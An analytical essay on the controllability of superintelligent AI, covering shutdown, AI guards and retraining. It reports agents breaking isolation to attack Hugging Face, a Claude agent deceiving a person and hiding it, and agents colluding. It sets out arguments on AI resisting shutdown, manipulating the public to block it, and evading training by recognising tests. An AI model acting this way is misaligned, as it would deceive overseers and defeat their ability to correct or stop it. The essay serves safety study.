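He also argues against having one AI supervise another, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The argument doesn't apply when the supervised system has to supply a proof, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. The valve checker only does arithmetic on ranges, and it could check a formula just as reliably if a much cleverer program had written it.

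### Perfect control and useful control

Yampolskiy draws on the halting problem as part of a wider case against controllability. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make those decisions themselves and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter.

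This means that no guard could anticipate a superintelligence's every move, but other predictions are still possible. A weak chess player cannot foresee a champion program's moves, but he can foresee that he will lose, and that each of the program's bishops will stay on squares of one colour, because the rules require it. A well-made constraint might limit a superintelligence as the rules limit the bishop. But if people have left a gap in the constraint, they should expect a superintelligence to find it by a route they hadn't thought of.

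Yampolskiy also argues that advanced AI would be unexplainable, because an accurate explanation of some of its decisions would be too complicated for people to follow and a simple one would leave out something important. People who approved decisions based on such explanations would not really control those decisions. They could still refuse any proposal that nobody can explain, just as the checker refuses the uncapped formula, but they would then refuse some good proposals too, possibly including cures for diseases.

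He argues from unverifiability that people can never be completely certain a system is safe, because the software or person that verifies it might be wrong, and so might whatever verifies the verifier. He accepts that one can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. For anything as complicated as a superintelligence, this is a good argument against certainty, but engineers have never been certain that aeroplanes are safe either. How confident engineers need to be depends on what would happen if they were wrong.

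Another of Yampolskiy's arguments uses the order "Disobey!" An AI disobeys whether or not it follows this order, so no machine can follow every order. But a car that ignores "Disobey!" and stops whenever its passenger says "Stop" is still useful.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses the same paradox for the first of its five limits, which she calls incompleteness. She defines complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Either the paradox or a single scenario in which the requirements fail is enough to rule out perfect obedience.

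Her second limit, indeterminacy, is that no finite set of rules captures morality. Her example is a self-driving car that can avoid a group of pedestrians only by crashing into a barrier and endangering its passengers. Moral theories differ on what the car should do. This is a problem for writing a complete moral code into an AI, but it is a much weaker objection to containment, because engineers can keep a computer off a network without first settling such moral questions.

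On incorrigibility, she cites work showing that particular designs can fail to preserve a shutdown command, for instance when a system builds a successor that ignores it. These failures are evidence that the problem is difficult, but unlike the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, they don't rule out untried designs.

In her argument for unverifiability, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. It wants to build a more powerful successor and to prove in advance that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this if both use the same proof system. According to the theorem, if a system can prove the statement "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can prove X. A system that could prove this statement for every X could therefore prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. So Deep Thought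 1.0 cannot trust in advance everything its successor proves. It could still check the successor's proofs one at a time, or prove that the successor has an 80 percent cap on its valve.

Haider's last limit is incomputability, for which she relies on Alfonseca and colleagues. Although her title calls containment impossible, she ends by recommending imperfect containment. She wants developers to monitor systems while they run, detect departures from expected behaviour and keep people involved in decisions. She thinks formal verification can still be useful as an approximation.

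Yampolskiy is more pessimistic, but even he describes a possible balance in which people give up some of an AI's capability in return for some control. He says such a system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk. This is hard to reconcile with his view that there is no partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. If the balance he describes is possible, people can have useful control without the perfect control that his proofs rule out.

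### Machinery that maintains itself

Systems theorist Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has written about Landry's ideas for a wider audience, give an argument that doesn't depend on undecidability. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an online introduction to the theory, concludes that it is impossible in principle to build a fully self-sufficient system of machines that remains compatible with biological life. If so, the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it.

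Landry and Ellen's argument starts from machinery that learns and makes its own replacement parts without human help. Its parts and programs vary over time, and variants whose effects help them last or get copied become more common, whether or not any machine intends this. Machines also need different conditions from people. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, and chip factories use chemicals that are poisonous to people. Control systems could correct some harmful changes, but Landry and Ellen argue that these systems can measure and respond to only a small fraction of the machinery's effects, while selection acts on all of them. Over a long enough time, conditions on the planet would therefore come to suit the machines and become lethal to people.

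This could happen even if the first machines had goals that people liked, which is a reason to doubt that alignment at the start would be enough. But the outcome isn't certain just because selection acts on more effects than any controller can track. By Ashby's law, a regulator has to deal only with the disturbances that threaten what it protects. Chip factories already melt silicon while their workers stand nearby at room temperature, because the heat stays in the furnace. Landry and Ellen could fairly reply that people today can close a factory that poisons its neighbours, but might be unable to close one that could run without them.

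Selection also requires variants that survive copying, and engineers can make copying errors very rare. If three copies of an instruction each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, a majority vote among them goes wrong only about three times in a million, and more copies would reduce this further. Redundancy protects less against changes that a system makes deliberately as it learns, because the system would then copy the new version faithfully.

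The word "indefinitely" makes the argument look stronger than it is. If the chance of losing control were 1 percent in every century, people would almost certainly lose it eventually. But if the chance were 1 percent in the first century and halved each century after that, the chance of ever losing control would be less than 2 percent. To establish an impossibility, Landry and Ellen would have to show that no control system could improve fast enough to keep the total risk low. They give reasons to think such improvement would be difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible.

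If they are right, the argument also gives little support to the reactor analogy. The selection process they describe would eventually defeat the constraints whether engineers added them before or after the machinery existed.

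## Whether a running superintelligence could be stopped

Landry and Ellen describe a loss of control that might take centuries, but under Premise 3 people could discover a loss of control in an afternoon, when they tried to switch a superintelligence off and failed. According to the premise, such a system could prevent people from imposing new constraints, and switching it off is about the simplest constraint. Defenders of the premise argue that the system would have a reason to stay on, would act faster than people, and would run in too many places for any one switch to stop it. Opponents answer each argument and add that other AI systems could help people stop it.

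### Which failures have to combine

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers trace an accident back to the failures that would produce it. Engineers use such diagrams for nuclear plants. In this one, the accident is a superintelligence that seizes control and causes a global catastrophe, and six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

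- an AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself;
- people build an AI that can start this process;
- containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity;
- people try to give the AI safe goals and fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from using its advantage to cause a catastrophe.

A superintelligence that is already running meets some version of the first two conditions by assumption, which leaves four. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on them, because they think too little is known. If each of the four had a 50 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 6 percent. But these conditions, like Hendrycks and colleagues' layers of protection, may not be independent. If containment has a 50 percent chance of failing, and each of the other three conditions is 90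 percent likely once containment has failed, the chance of a catastrophe is about 36 percent.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" for anything that keeps the AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", including limits on self-improvement, restrictions built into its hardware or software, and other AIs that hold it back. Their tree has no separate place for switching the system off. They take the term "decisive strategic advantage" from Bostrom, who uses it to mean enough power for complete world domination. By definition, nobody can shut down a system with that much power against its will. But a system could resist a particular shutdown with far less power. If it runs in one laboratory, it only has to overcome the people there.

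Barrett and Baum also assume, while granting that others may disagree, that losing control isn't a catastrophe in itself. On that assumption, a superintelligence with good goals can still save people after containment fails. For someone who thinks losing control is itself a catastrophe, the last three conditions no longer matter, and preventing catastrophe depends entirely on containment.

### The incentive to stay on

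The argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being overridden goes back to Omohundro and Bostrom. In Barrett and Baum's summary, Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any simple goal, even playing chess well, could be unsafe, because an AI might hoard the world's resources to play better. By the same reasoning, the AI would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could then no longer play.

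Suppose an agent finishes its task 90 percent of the time if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody switches it off first. It then succeeds 81 percent of the time. If it could disable the switch without any risk, it would succeed 90 percent of the time, so it would have a reason to disable it even if it didn't fear death or dislike people. But if tampering with the switch brought a 20 percent chance that people would notice and shut it down at once, its success rate would fall to 72 percent, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. The incentive to resist therefore grows with the agent's ability to get away with it, so good behaviour while the agent is weak tells us little about how it would behave if it became more capable.

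*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence would very likely behave as if it had goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's understanding.

The usual reply is that a trained system need not pursue goals in this way. The calculation above counts being switched off as a failure, but an AI that has learned to translate documents until its user tells it to stop loses nothing by stopping. Developers train a language model on examples and ratings rather than writing a goal into it. The result may be closer to a set of habits, one of which could be stopping when asked. Designers might also train a system to treat correction as part of its job.

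This reply shows that the incentive isn't inevitable, but it has to hold for every powerful system, or at least every one that could defeat the rest. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira and the AI designer Craig Kaplan argue about whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" AI that wants to conquer the universe. If they couldn't, it would matter little that most AIs had no such ambition.

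Others hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would become cooperative on its own. Barrett and Baum report the suggestion that game theory might lead intelligent minds towards altruism, and note that several authors dispute it. Game theory favours cooperation between parties who will meet again and can help or hurt each other, but it gives less reason to expect kindness from a system that no longer needs anything from people and has nothing to fear from them.

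Recent evidence about trained systems partly supports both sides. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He thinks current methods produce models that pursue high scores. He argues that such models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a careers charity's summary of three lectures he gave in November 2026. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

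*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one of Christiano's examples. The UK AI Security Institute gave a difficult challenge to an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude. In Christiano's words, the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle", then deceived the person in its way and hid what it had done. Nobody had given it the goal of deceiving anyone, but deception was useful for the task, which is much what we would expect from Omohundro's argument.

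But the case supports only a narrower claim, that a trained system may treat people as obstacles to whatever it is doing at the time. It is not evidence that the agent had a goal of staying on. An agent pursuing a high score has a reason to resist a shutdown only if the shutdown would keep it from getting that score, and it might stop without resisting once the task was over. The narrower claim is still enough for premise 3 if people try to interrupt such a system in the middle of a task.

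### Speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that physically confining a superhuman intelligence would be impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner has almost two years to think for every minute that passes for the masters.

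Aguirre's example of a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of her company's pace makes the same point with a much smaller ratio. During a one-hour meeting, 50 hours pass at the company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass, which is ten ordinary working weeks, and when she returns from a two-week holiday, almost two years have passed there. She can't read everything the company produces, so she reads summaries, and her staff decide what goes into them. She can't approve every decision either, so she approves general policies.

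She has these problems even with a loyal staff. Disloyal staff could also do a lot after she notices something odd and before she finishes asking about it. If trouble grows fifty times as fast, the time available to respond shrinks to less than a fiftieth of what it was.

Others object that physical action stays slow. Suppose a project takes a human team 100 days of thinking and 100 days of building, shipping and waiting for concrete to set. If an AI did the thinking 50 times faster, the project would take 102 days instead of 200. Thinking a million times faster, as in Vinge's example, would save only about two more days. Cutting the power is also a physical act, and a system can't undo it just by thinking quickly.

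This is a good reply to stories in which a superintelligence builds a new industry overnight, but a weaker one to harms that require no building. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face over three days in July 2026, using only existing computers. Christiano expects more powerful systems to be able to carry out cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns, create new weapons, and take over robots and other infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Creating a new weapon probably takes some slow physical work, but taking over existing robots takes much less.

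Physical action is also slow for the people trying to stop the system. Officials have to meet, lawyers have to work out who has authority to give the order, and engineers have to drive to the site. A fast system can use all that time to plan. So this slowness helps people only if the system's plan contains more slow steps than theirs, or if they start early enough. They may not, because the slow steps in the system's plan could look innocent. If companies are already filling their factories with robots for ordinary commercial reasons, nobody will treat another delivery as a warning.

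### Copies and chips

People who couldn't keep up with a superintelligence might still be able to shut it down if it ran in one place, but this would be harder if it ran in many. *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026) gives three reasons why a superintelligent model would be dangerous: it could quickly kill or impoverish billions of people, it could be very different from its predecessors, and nobody could easily alter it after its developer had distributed it widely. The essay adds that the combination is worse than the sum of the parts. For example, people would have time to track down the copies of a widely distributed model if it did harm slowly, and they would at least know where to find a fast one if it ran in a single building.

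If people try to shut down a system at 100 sites, and each attempt has an independent 99 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37 percent. Christiano thinks that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. By this calculation, shutting them all down would seem hopeless.

Cutting the power to a building would stop every copy of a superintelligence running inside it, and a billion copies might run in only a few thousand buildings. Large AI models need specialised chips, and the biggest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, so they are hard to hide from power companies or satellite imagery. Few companies make the chips, and few can afford to buy them in large numbers. A partial shutdown would also help. If people closed 99 of 100 equal sites, the system would be left with one hundredth of its hardware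 and might run slowly enough for them to find the last site.

There may also be few people to persuade. Tom Reed interviewed Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Irving thinks one could probably list fewer than ten people who could slow AI development if they all agreed to, including the heads of the AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries. He adds that the company heads don't want to hear this argument. His claim is also only about slowing development, which is easier than stopping a system that is working against those people.

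Outsiders can see a data centre, but not what its chips are doing. Tom Milton's company builds tools for checking how people use AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks that if the United States and China agreed within the next month to pause training new models, they could verify each other's compliance only by shutting data centres down entirely. His company is testing a better method, in which a separate server repeats some of a data centre's work and checks that an agreed model accounts for all of the data centre's network traffic. Anthropic has reported a related prototype. Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers in the world work on the problem.

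Shutting everything down at once is the simplest method technically, because nobody has to know which chips the dangerous system is using. It is also the most disruptive, and the disruption grows as hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on the same chips, which could make officials afraid to order a shutdown even if it would work. Suppose officials think an alarm has a one-in-twenty chance of being real. They should order the shutdown if the disaster would do more than twenty times as much harm as the shutdown, and human extinction easily passes that test. But on average nineteen of every twenty such shutdowns would be responses to false alarms. Each would do harm and lead to an inquiry, and officials might find it hard to order the next one.

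The reply also assumes that the owners of the chips are willing to help. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), Christiano worries that AI companies are not secure enough. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. Some copies would then run on chips whose owners did not intend to switch them off. The data centres would be as visible as before, but a government that wanted to close one in another country would need that country's consent or a way to force it.

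### AI systems as guards

If people are too slow to watch a superintelligence, perhaps other AIs could do it. Barak expects people to use AI to strengthen their own defences as capabilities grow. An AI monitor as fast as the system it watches would solve most of the slow chief executive's problem, because she could employ an auditor who works at the company's pace.

In an ambitious version of this idea, Kaplan wants to give millions of people their own "personal superintelligence" and connect these systems in networks whose members check one another's work faster than people can think. Shapira reports that Kaplan puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 percent and thinks the personal systems would bring it below 1 percent and the networks below 0.01 percent. These reductions are his own expectations for a design that nobody has tested at that scale, so the last figure in particular deserves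 little confidence.

Barrett and Baum call this approach AI enforcement and say the guards must be both able and motivated to stop other AIs. They think more intelligent AIs would tend to make more effective guards, which gives designers a reason to make the guards superintelligent. They also warn that the first superintelligence might gain an advantage that later ones could never overcome. In that case nobody could add guards afterwards, so the first system would have to be designed as a guard.

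The guards' motivation may matter more than their ability. Suppose a guard stops a rogue system 95 percent of the time if it is trustworthy, but there is a 20 percent chance that it has the same fault as the rogue and does nothing. Overall, the guard succeeds 76 percent of the time. Raising the 95 percent to 99 increases the overall rate only to 79 percent, while halving the chance of a shared fault increases it to nearly 86 percent. Training the guard by the same method as the system it guards is therefore a mistake, even if the guard is very capable, because both may end up with the same fault.

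There is some evidence that AI agents can side with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The other 500 or so stayed out of it, but an AI guard would also have to act to stop an attack.

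This doesn't show that AI guards would fail, because the agents were taking a test and nobody had asked them to watch one another. Banks have a similar problem with human staff, and they deal with it by having people with different duties and rewards do the checking. Developers could likewise take their guards from a different company, train them differently, and reward them for finding faults. This would be easier if, as Barak expects, there are many AIs from many companies. But according to BetaKit, Christiano thinks that people will soon have to rely on AI to review AI, because large parts of AI development will be too hard for them to follow, and that AIs can obscure what they are doing. Somebody still has to judge whether the guards are doing their job, which gets harder as more of the guards' work becomes too difficult for people to check.

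### Christiano's lectures on shutting AI down

Christiano brought together several of these arguments in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. He leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he spoke only for himself. According to Field, Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the series, compared supervising a superintelligence to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult.

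In the first lecture, Christiano defined an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as people do now. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. He regards such a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody dies, so the last three conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree offer him little comfort.

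The second lecture, *Staying in control of self-improving AI* (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026), was about whether such systems would succeed if they tried. Much of what Christiano said about shutdown concerned the people it depends on. Someone has to decide that the danger is real, the people who run the computers have to carry out the order, and the public has to put up with the consequences. An AI that wanted to prevent a shutdown could try to influence all of them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that it could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals".

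He asked his audience to imagine a government taking dramatic action to shut AI down or reassert control. An AI could create enough confusion that a person on the street wouldn't know whether the trouble came from AI itself or from a government or technology company abusing it. Some people would then defend the system because they sincerely believed they were resisting a power grab. Knowing where the data centre was wouldn't help the government much if the soldiers outside disagreed about whom they were protecting.

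Rivalry between countries and companies would make agreement even harder. According to BetaKit, Christiano pointed out that giving up these systems is risky while others keep using them. A government that closed its data centres first might put itself at a disadvantage, even if it was right about the danger.

This objection is serious because the shutdown could fail in this way even if data centres are few and visible. But people don't always need to agree on what is happening before they stop something. On 11 September 2001, the US aviation authorities ordered civilian aircraft to land, and thousands did so within a few hours. The authorities didn't know how many planes had been hijacked, but they didn't need to, because the order covered all of them. The circumstances helped, though, because almost every pilot wanted to obey, one country controlled the airspace, and no one was telling the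 pilots that the order itself was the attack. A government that wants a similar result with data centres would have to decide in advance who may give the order and how operators will recognise it as genuine.

Christiano's argument is also stronger once millions of people rely on a system. Public confusion matters much less while the system exists only inside one company, where a handful of managers could stop it without asking anybody. The worry at that stage is whether they would notice a problem in time and be willing to give up the system.

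He thinks AI could go from having relatively moderate effects to producing superhuman systems in just a few months. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports the evidence he gave in the second lecture. On a set of tasks that take freelance workers about ten hours, the share on which AI systems did acceptable work had risen in a year from less than 2 percent to about 40 percent. He also said that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had seen. He now thought a sustained acceleration about two-thirds likely, up from about 50 percent two months before the lecture, though he had low confidence in the data behind this.

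His estimates of the danger have risen quickly too. Infobae notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. By mid-November he was telling Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He says any such number is a subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind it. The increase probably reflects both large changes in the world and an estimate that was never very firm.

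thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a sympathetic commentary, remarks that except for the timing, this is close to the picture Christiano might have given in 2016. One could take that as a sign that his theory predicted well. One could also take it as a sign that he would have read almost any rapid progress as confirmation. The Claude agent and the attack on Hugging Face count somewhat in favour of the first interpretation, since a sceptic in 2016 would hardly have predicted either.

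In the third lecture, Christiano said that "our brakes are not good enough" may already be a fair description, and that developers should probably slow down now until they have the means to slow down later. He meant that they would stop training bigger and smarter models, while people kept using the ones they have. He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides further development is unsafe only after the important technology has already reached an adversary. It would then have to either continue with something it thinks is dangerous or stop while another country goes on.

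Christiano thinks people can't count on stopping an advanced AI with the institutions and security they have now, which is the weak reading of the conclusion. He doesn't claim that nobody could ever stop one, since that would make it pointless to build better ways of doing so. He also uses "engineered" more broadly than the reactor example suggests, because most of the constraints he wants are agreements, inspections and chains of command.

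### What happened in 2026

Agents based on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the company's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

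Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents nine days after it began, a week after it ended, and four days after Hugging Face had told the public. OpenAI could still act against the agents on the 20th, which suggests that they had not put themselves beyond its reach, but by then it was too late to interrupt the attack.

The other case took longer to discover. Agents accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and OpenAI knew about it in August, at least one month and possibly almost three months later.

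These events offer some support for the view that a dangerous system could be stopped. A person eventually noticed, and the company identified the systems responsible and acted against them. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano himself says that the Hugging Face attack and similar events caused "very small-scale harms". METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. A company can also stop work on its own system before anyone is in danger. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI paused its biggest training project after finding that its model Astra was alarmingly good at hacking, although it later released Astra without tests that could prove it safe.

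The delays support the other side. If the agents had worked at the pace of Aguirre's company, OpenAI's nine-day delay would have given them 450 days of work. People had meant to isolate the agents, but the isolation failed. Nothing in the record suggests the agents would have been hard to stop on the first day, but nobody at OpenAI knew then that there was anything to stop. Christiano adds that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, could do irreversible harm.

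He also thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents ended up in control of the computers that were running their own test. By his account, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. In his other example, the Claude agent did treat people as an obstacle, which shows that current systems can do so. But that was a different model from a different company, in a different test, so the two cases can't simply be combined. There is still no sign of an ambition to take over completely.

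In a television interview reported in 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, Hinton compares the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He says there has been no Chernobyl yet, but there will be one, and people may come to their senses then. At Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening for hours and part of the core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactivity. The comparison fits OpenAI's slow discovery quite well, but it fits less well on containment, because the barrier around the agents failed. The damage stayed small mostly because the agents' goal was fairly harmless. Hinton's hope that people would learn from an AI Chernobyl also requires that they survive it, which those who think there is only one attempt at superintelligence would deny.

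Since then, outsiders have learned more about how fast the companies are progressing, but only as much as the companies allow. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing some of the work. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic redacted much of the report. A government deciding whether to order a shutdown would depend on these companies for most of its information, but in July one of them learned what its own systems had done only after the victim announced the attack.

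The known detection delays may also be misleadingly short, because they cover only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. This matters more as systems get better at concealment. The Claude agent tried to hide what it had done, but evaluators caught it while testing for misbehaviour. Outside a test, fewer people would be looking for misbehaviour, and a more capable agent would have a better chance of hiding it.

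## Whether retraining can correct a system that turned out wrong

Shutting down an AI system ends its useful work, so developers who find a fault usually try to retrain the system instead. If retraining still worked on a superintelligence, premise 3 (that such a system could prevent new constraints) would be false as stated.

A model is in some ways easier to correct than a reactor or a person. It consists largely of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and its developers can read and change every one. They can run a million tests on a copy and then delete it. If a change makes the model worse, they can restore the previous version. The engineers who altered the RBMK reactors had to refit each one separately, whereas an AI company can correct one copy of a model and use it to replace all the others it runs. A teacher can't erase a lesson that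 went badly before trying a different one on the same child.

### How corrective training works

Suppose developers find that a model agrees with users who state false beliefs, a fault called sycophancy. They collect a thousand questions in which the user gets a fact wrong, and they score the model by how likely it is to correct the user. Then they calculate how much a small increase in each parameter would change the score, and they adjust every parameter by the rule

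new value = old value + step size × slope

A parameter's slope is the change in the score per unit of change in that parameter. If one parameter has a slope of 2, another has a slope of −1 and the step size is 0.01, the first parameter rises by 0.02 and the second falls by 0.01. Together, these changes raise the score by about 0.05. The developers then recalculate the slopes and repeat the process, often thousands of times. This method is called gradient descent because developers usually lower a measure of error instead of raising a measure of success.

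Developers can retrain a model without knowing what any particular parameter does. But they have to test the result on new questions, since the model may only have learned the right answers to the original thousand. They also have to look for new faults. A model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score on those thousand questions, but it would also contradict users who were right. Developers can only start this process once somebody has noticed a fault and knows how to score it.

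### Belrose and Pope's case

In their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes much of their argument and disagrees with it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

Belrose and Pope compare AI developers with parents. Parents can reward a child, punish her and set an example, but they can't calculate which changes to her brain would make her kind. Most people still turn out reasonably well despite these crude methods. Developers can calculate how to change every parameter in a model, so Belrose and Pope expect them to do better.

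Developers can also experiment more freely than psychologists can. They control all of the model's inputs and can test it in many simulated situations, with and without a proposed correction. Because they can reset its memory after each run, the model can't adapt to the experiments.

Belrose and Pope next consider a model that is secretly plotting to kill its developers. They think gradient descent would dismantle the plot, because the parts of the network it occupies could be helping the model score well instead. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* supports this argument. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its own effect on the score, so if a group of connected parameters causes bad behaviour, training weakens each one separately. A harmful mechanism that affected the score would therefore have great difficulty protecting itself.

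Belrose and Pope also think human values are simple enough for a network to learn early. In a later reply to critics, Pope says this means developers would get an aligned AI before one that could destroy civilisation by itself. Belrose and Pope think each generation of controllable AIs could then help people control the next, up to very high levels of capability. This last step matters most for a superintelligence because, if it works, people would never have to correct a system far beyond them without trustworthy help from AIs only slightly less capable than it.

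### Changing what nobody understands

Byrnes agrees that developers can view and adjust every parameter, but he thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably outputs "apple" rather than "banana" after a certain prompt. By contrast, if an aeroplane tended to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly. One commenter on Byrnes's post expects researchers to have good tools for answering such questions about language models in less than a decade.

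Soares makes a similar objection in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, writing that there is a huge gap between having a model's parameters and understanding what is going on inside it. He expects researchers to close the gap eventually, but he expects their discoveries to show how to make AIs more capable before they show how to align them. In that case, the research might shorten the time available for correction.

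Pope replies that Soares has misunderstood the argument. Gradient descent gives developers better control than rewards and punishments from outside would, even if they have no idea how the model works. The sycophancy example supports him, because the developers only needed a good way to score the behaviour. But when nobody can score the behaviour properly, gradient descent can make it worse. Suppose a model writes financial reports, and its checkers notice every arithmetic slip but only one in five false assumptions. A report with two slips loses two points and one with five false assumptions loses one point on average, so gradient descent would push the model towards the second report, even though it has more errors.

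Sam Marks raises a general version of this worry in a comment on Byrnes's post. He thinks training a model to produce work that looks good to evaluators could teach it to deceive them, even if it had found human values easy to learn, because the scoring would favour looking good over being good. He is very optimistic about language models that aren't much smarter than the smartest people, but he worries about much smarter systems that behave well in the laboratory and then act where people can't easily monitor them.

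Developers already struggle to trace faults to their source. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* describes how xAI's chatbot Grok made a series of antisemitic remarks after being instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, reported that changing the instructions hadn't worked because the problem was in the underlying model. Having access to every parameter of that model didn't show xAI which ones to change.

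### Holding on to the system

Developers can retrain only the copies of a model that they hold. If a company publishes a model, or a thief copies it, the other copies stay as they were unless whoever has them also wants to correct them. Byrnes doubts that everybody would. He expects some people to want an AI that pursues a goal single-mindedly, such as winning a war or making money, and others to release one just to see what happens. He would therefore expect a catastrophic takeover even if somebody discovered an easy way to control AI.

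A system could also put itself beyond correction. Soares objects that once an AI has overpowered people, they can't give it a bad score and retrain it. In another comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose says that while an AI is still reasoning, developers can cut the reasoning short, make the AI explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state. These are advantages over managing a person, but each requires that the developers still control the computers.

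A system that keeps learning while people use it would be harder to correct. Today's language models don't change their parameters as they reason, so the model people use can be identical to the one that was tested. Byrnes expects the most powerful AIs to be more like brains, which change as they think. He writes that once such an AI had read the morning newspaper, earlier experiments on it would be open to question. Belrose answers that developers could let the AI learn in various environments during the experiments and see what happens. That would show how its aims tend to change over the period tested, perhaps a month, but it would be weaker evidence about an AI that had been learning for ten years.

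Premise 3 is therefore weakest during development, when one company holds every copy and can run experiments before anyone depends on the result. At that stage, the main obstacle to correcting a model may be that the developers can't tell whether the correction has worked.

### A changed aim or a better-hidden one

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the example of a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. To anyone checking his record, he looks like a skilled, law-abiding trader. Punishing him might make him honest or just more careful, and his record would be clean in both cases. Similarly, if developers train a model to stop deceiving people and then find no deception, they can't tell from that alone whether the model has become honest or better at hiding its deception.

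A calculation shows how gradient descent could produce the unwanted result. Suppose a model deceives people half the time and recognises 95 percent of its training exercises as exercises. For simplicity, assume one parameter sets how often it deceives when it recognises an exercise, and another sets how often it deceives when it doesn't. The second parameter affects only 5 percent of the exercises, so its gradient is a nineteenth of the other's. By the time the deception rate falls from 50 percent to zero in recognised exercises, it has fallen by only 2.6 percentage points in unrecognised ones.

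The developers would then measure an overall deception rate of about 2.4 percent, but the model would still deceive people using it outside tests about 47 percent of the time. Training for another 18 times as long would remove the remaining deception, as long as the model got no better at recognising exercises. If it recognised all of them, the second parameter would have a slope of zero, and no amount of training would change that parameter.

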